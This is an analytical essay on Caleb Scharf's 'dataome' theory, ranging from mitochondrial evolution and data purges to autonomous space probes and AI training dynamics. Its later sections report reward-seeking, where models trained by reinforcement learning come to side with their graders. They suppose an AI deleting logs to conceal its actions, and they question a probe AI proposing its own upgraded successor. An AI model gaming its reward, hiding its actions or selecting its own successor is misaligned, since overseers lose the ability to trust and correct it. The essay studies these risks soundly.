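Scharf's claim that complex life has preserved mitochondria "with few genetic changes across a billion years" is misleading. Their bacterial ancestor probably had thousands of genes, and a human mitochondrion has 37. Many of the others disappeared, and some moved into the cell's nucleus, where genes now encode more than a thousand of the proteins that mitochondria use. Much of the loss happened early, and the remaining genes have been fairly stable in animals, which may be what Scharf has in mind. But a mitochondrion can no longer live on its own, and the cell controls how it divides and breaks it down when it is faulty.

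In 2018 Scharf found it unsettling that humans might be organelles of their own data, but by 2021 he was offering much the same idea as a comfort. The biology fits his earlier reaction better, because people preserved in this way would probably lose most of their independence.

The analogy may be too gloomy in one respect. A cell loses nothing by standardising its mitochondria, because they all make the same energy-carrying molecule. But people who live identical, closely managed lives might stop producing novelty, in which case a machine world would have a reason to leave them some freedom. Perhaps they wouldn't need much, since Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber in a Soviet prison workshop. It is also unclear from the argument how many people a machine world would keep. It might need only a few thousand of today's eight billion.

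In some cells, mitochondria have even lost the function Scharf has in mind, supplying energy. *Giardia*, a gut parasite, lives where there is little oxygen and gets its energy in other ways. It still has tiny remnants of mitochondria, which make no energy but assemble clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla, has no mitochondria at all. Its ancestors had them, but also acquired bacterial genes for assembling the iron-sulphur clusters elsewhere in the cell. Once this substitute was in place, the cell could lose its mitochondria.

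Humans, like any useful partner, would be safe only while they did something the host couldn't get elsewhere. A machine that posed good problems would not make people redundant straight away, because the dataome still needs them to mine its metals and repair its power lines, much as *Giardia* still needs the remnants of its mitochondria. Scharf's prediction, however, is about a future in which people are kept for the novelty they provide. If machines took over the other work and also had their own source of novelty, his argument would give no reason for people to be kept. That source could be less inventive than humans if it used few enough resources.

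Scharf can reply that cases like *Monocercomonoides* are extremely rare, and that nearly all complex cells have kept their mitochondria for well over a billion years. That is a fair point about blind evolution, but no one was trying to design a replacement for mitochondria, whereas several research groups are trying to build open-ended machines. If they succeed, people may remain only if someone decides to keep them, so it will no longer be reassuring that the outcome needs no decision.

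## Control, autonomy and risk in Scharf's remarks on AI

Scharf predicts that natural selection will preserve people, a prediction that leaves them nothing to decide. But his practical proposals depend on people still being able to decide a good deal, at least about which data they keep.

### Purges, credits and vanishing pictures

In his 2018 essay, Scharf suggested purging the dataome of "energy-wasting junk". He admitted this might not be popular and offered two ways to encourage it. One was a system of data credits, like those households get for feeding solar power into the grid. The other was to make losing data appealing, which he called a Snapchat approach, after the app whose pictures disappear once the recipient has seen them.

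Scharf didn't explain what would earn a credit. If a company paid people for every file they deleted, they could create worthless files just to delete them. Charging for storage would avoid this, but cloud companies already do that and data keeps growing. Automatic expiry looks more promising because people only have to save the few files they care about, but it would have destroyed the ancient merchant's sales notes that he values. The purge is also hard to reconcile with his hopes for keeping records. He told Garfield that the more history people keep, the better things seem likely to be, and he imagined descendants building virtual worlds out of today's records.

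Scharf thought the relationship between humans and the dataome might become the only symbiosis in nature that one party consciously manages, and he found it hard to say how robust it would be over evolutionary time. Farming looks like an older example. Shepherds decide which sheep breed, and both sheep and shepherds have multiplied for some 10,000 years. But shepherds eat better when they manage their flocks well, while the savings from deleting a thousand photos are small and go to the company that pays for the electricity.

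In his 2021 Los Angeles Times op-ed, Scharf hoped that seeing the dataome as a living thing would show people how to "sway the symbiosis" toward their own benefit. The only concrete step he named was to honour the engineers and coders who save energy as much as any green new deal. When Garfield later raised the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently makes it cheaper and so increases total use, Scharf didn't address it.

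Scharf told Garfield that the dataome may not be entirely within human control. People can still try to manage it, because their decisions help determine which data survives. But voluntary restraint tends to disappear under competition, since a firm that deletes its records may lose to one that keeps everything and trains better AI on it. A rule that bound all the competitors would avoid this problem, but he hasn't proposed one. Even if selection preserves people without anyone deciding that it should, it could preserve them in conditions they would hate, so there would still be a reason to manage the dataome.

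### From Viking to a probe with its own questions

Scharf's most detailed account of autonomous machines is about spacecraft. It appears in *Astrobiology in the Time of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), written for a collection marking 50 years since NASA's two Viking landers reached Mars. Each lander's 18 kilobytes of memory held enough instructions to run it for its first 22 days without contact with Earth. Each also had to land by itself, because the descent took about seven minutes and a radio exchange with Earth took about 40. The lander used its own motion data and radar readings to throttle its engines.

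The Viking lander was autonomous in that no human intervened, but engineers had decided in advance how it would respond. Scharf argues that most spacecraft still work this way. The Perseverance rover has processors more than 1,700 times as fast as Viking's, and a program called AEGIS lets it choose rocks to measure, but mission scientists set the criteria beforehand.

Scharf says machine learning changes this because a system that learns from data can in effect program itself. He describes probes that would analyse measurements as they came in, judge whether they supported or undermined a hypothesis, and change their plans to follow up. This would allow "open-ended" research without waiting for human input. The case for such autonomy is strongest far from the Sun, where signals take hours to reach Earth. A radio signal from Neptune takes about four hours, so a probe there that requested instructions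 about an erupting plume would wait at least eight hours for a reply.

The word "open-ended" seems to conflict with what Scharf said in 2021, when he argued that a machine world would keep people because nobody had built a machine capable of open-endedness. He may mean something weaker here, such as choosing the next measurement in a search that humans began. But he also suggests that the AI might pursue "new science goals as they emerge", which is close to thinking of the next problem to solve. The paper never mentions the dataome, so he doesn't address the conflict.

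His opinion of what machines can discover also seems to have risen. He told Garfield he suspected that machine-learning systems were not original at all and only assembled complicated correlations. In 2026 he writes that AI might "just possibly, achieve what humans have not", a general understanding of what makes something alive. He imagines a model that has learned biochemistry, energy use and the behaviour of whole organisms, and could recognise life "on our behalf" even if nobody could define it. Such an AI would supply the kind of novelty that his machine world was supposed to need from humans.

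### What people still control on Viking 2.0

The paper ends with an imagined successor to Viking. Its design might start with a single prompt to a foundation model, a large AI model trained on very broad data. The model would work with human engineers, scientists and project managers to choose instruments that suited both the science and its own need for data. On arrival, the AI would be "the thinking component of the mission", considering possible histories of the planet and deciding what to measure next. It could then send home the best design for the following mission, including an upgraded version of itself trained on the new data.

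People keep control mainly at the beginning, when they choose to fly the mission, write the prompt and build the hardware, and at the end, when they decide whether to accept the AI's proposals. In between, they give up the choice of what to investigate. Astronauts on Mars would keep more control, because without the signal delay they could direct robots themselves or discuss a research plan with an AI in ordinary language.

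The paper doesn't say who would decide if the AI and the engineers disagreed, or whether controllers on Earth could overrule it. The self-upgrade deserves more attention than Scharf gives it, because a team that routinely accepted the upgrades its AI proposed would be letting the AI choose its own successor.

Scharf also wants scientists to study the trained models. A model trained on Martian data stores relationships between features of the data, and some of these may point to variables that no instrument measured directly. He calls the models a "living record" of the mission. His purpose is to learn about life and Mars, but similar methods might help engineers find out why a probe had started skipping half its targets.

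None of this concerns an AI that pursues aims of its own, but that omission doesn't mean much, because a review of space science for a Viking anniversary has little reason to discuss the subject. A probe near Neptune also has limited fuel, a few instruments and nobody within reach, so the worst it could do is waste an expensive mission. The same freedom would be riskier in an AI that ran a power grid.

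### Descendants in space

Scharf's recent remarks about the distant future are relaxed, and out of context they could be mistaken for remarks about AI. Scientific American interviewed him for *Is Space the Place for Earth's Next Evolutionary Leap?* about his 2025 book *The Giant Leap*, in which he calls the spread of life into the solar system the "Dispersal". He compares it to the way organisms scattered across the Galápagos Islands became different species. People in space may likewise become something present humans would not recognise, and he said such changes "aren't necessarily bad things".

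Scharf was talking about descendants of Earth's life who had adapted to new places, not about machines taking over from living people against their wishes. He came closer to discussing machine successors when he told Garfield that someone looking back from five billion years in the future might find that the age of microbes was short, and that some sophisticated mixture of biology and machinery followed it and lasted much longer. He was making a point about what astronomers should look for on other planets, and he didn't say whether he would welcome this future on Earth.

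In the same Scientific American interview, the interviewer asked Scharf how he stayed optimistic while NASA faced budget cuts and a government shutdown had put him on furlough. He answered that events were "out of any one group's control", because so many companies and countries now have reasons to go to space that exploration no longer depends on any one of them. He had no hope of a unified master plan for humanity in space and thought that was fine.

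This is reassuring about spaceflight because the worry was that it might stop. Scharf doesn't apply the same sentence to AI, but someone who feared that AI was advancing too fast would find it alarming, since it would mean that no company or government could slow AI down.

A passage from *The Giant Leap*, quoted in The Planetary Society's *Book Club Edition* (2026), attributes the coming change in our species to the enormous expanse of space and calls a "cultural enlightenment from within" unlikely. As in Scharf's prediction about machines and people, circumstances bring about the outcome without anyone having to choose it.

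### Scharf on AI itself

In February 2026, a popular-science books blog asked Scharf in its *Five Way Interview* whether AI, rather than space, might be the next frontier in the evolution of life. He answered that it could be both, because space missions will need more AI and may also lead to new kinds of it. He thought AI could help life overcome its biological limits by becoming "our space-worthy avatars for many things". An avatar acts on someone's behalf, so the word implies that the AI will keep doing what people want.

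His comments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are equally practical. The 2026 paper describes these models as a way for astronauts to talk to machines and as one part of larger models that could help with mission planning and report writing.

Scharf came closest to discussing danger with Garfield, where he dismissed talk of AI overwhelming us because, he said, the real singularity is in the past. We can't tell from that whether a particular AI system might harm people in 2030. He also warned that there was "no guarantee" the partnership with the dataome wouldn't end in disaster, but he meant that the energy burden could wreck the conditions for life.

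Neither the 2026 paper nor the interviews with Garfield, Scientific American and the books blog contain a view on how governments should regulate AI, or on whether an AI might turn against its makers. This can't be due to unfamiliarity with machine minds, since Nautilus described Scharf in 2018 as a founder of YHouse, an institute that studies human and machine consciousness. He may think the risk is small, or that it is serious and a matter for other specialists.

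### Spreading data or pursuing an aim

Scharf's theory deals with only one way an AI could act against people, which is by helping data to spread in ways that harm them. He gave Garfield the example of deepfakes, which developers can make by setting one algorithm to produce fakes and another to detect them. Over millions of rounds, each forces the other to improve. Scharf thought that this contest drives innovation but also uses ever more energy, perhaps to people's detriment. That may happen even if neither algorithm has a goal beyond winning its round and every user gets exactly the video they asked for.

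AI safety researchers usually worry about an AI that has picked up an aim in training and pursues it against its users' wishes. That aim might not involve spreading data. The AI might, for example, delete logs to conceal what it had done, which would make the dataome smaller. Deleting data such as cat pictures would not stop an AI from pursuing such an aim, and an obedient AI could still produce large amounts of useless data if people told it to.

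### How training selects traits

Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model tries many answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Traits outside the grading criteria can also spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The aim is to replace arguments about what training ought to do with quantities that researchers can test.

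Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change in a trait follows the Price equation, which George Price developed to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, *T* is the model's average for the trait, and ω is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if the answers that become more likely also tend to show the trait. The last term covers changes in the same answer's score, and it is zero if the score depends only on the answer itself.

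Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time. Of every 100 answers, 45 are correct and agree with the user, 15 are correct and disagree, 10 are wrong and agree, and 30 are wrong and disagree, so the model agrees with the user 55% of the time. A training step that rewards only correctness then raises the share of correct answers to 80%, so ω is 4/3 for correct answers and 1/2 for wrong ones. The 45 correct answers that agree become 60, and the 10 wrong answers that agree become 5. Agreement rises to 65%, even though the training step didn't reward it.

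Soubki and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 8,192 possible prompt-and-answer pairs. The trait had no effect on reward, but it spread when it tended to accompany good answers and declined when they made it accompany bad ones. They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half the training hints were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. This is a less clear-cut case of hitchhiking than the simulation, because a weak model can earn reward fairly well by copying hints that are often right.

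Reward-seeking, in which a model comes to pursue whatever its grader rewards, is the trait that worries safety researchers most. Apollo Research's framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. Training reinforces a trick for solving chess puzzles only on chess puzzles, but it can reinforce working out what the grader wants on every task.

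Evidence of reward-seeking in real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions of one OpenAI model, taken from a training run without safety training, sided with their grader more than earlier versions did. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. Both results could be right, since the models and their training differ, but they mean that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

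### Is it the same selection?

Scharf does not compare the dataome with AI training, but in both, a feature can become common because of what it happens to accompany, without anyone wanting it to. Applying the Price equation to his case, with ω as the number of copies a text leaves relative to the average and *s* as whether the text is false, would show very little, because the equation holds for any population whose mix changes, including the coins in a jar.

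The differences matter more. A developer writes the reward, watches the results and can stop the run, so training is more like sheep breeding than like the growth of the dataome, where no one sets the reward. A trained AI agent, unlike a song or a file format, can also represent a goal and choose actions to reach it. If training gave it an aim of its own, one part of the dataome would have something like a wish as well as an evolutionary interest.

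The two processes may also influence each other. Developers train models on text from the internet, which now includes a lot of other models' output. A trait that made a model's output spread widely could therefore appear in later models, so the spread of data would help shape AI systems. The strength of this effect depends on how carefully developers filter the text they collect.

Soubki and colleagues recommend that developers monitor models throughout training for traits they did not mean to reward. This comes closer to the consciously managed symbiosis Scharf hopes for than any of his own proposals do. It is also easier than purging the world's data, because a single company can do it for its own model, but it works only for traits that someone has thought to measure.
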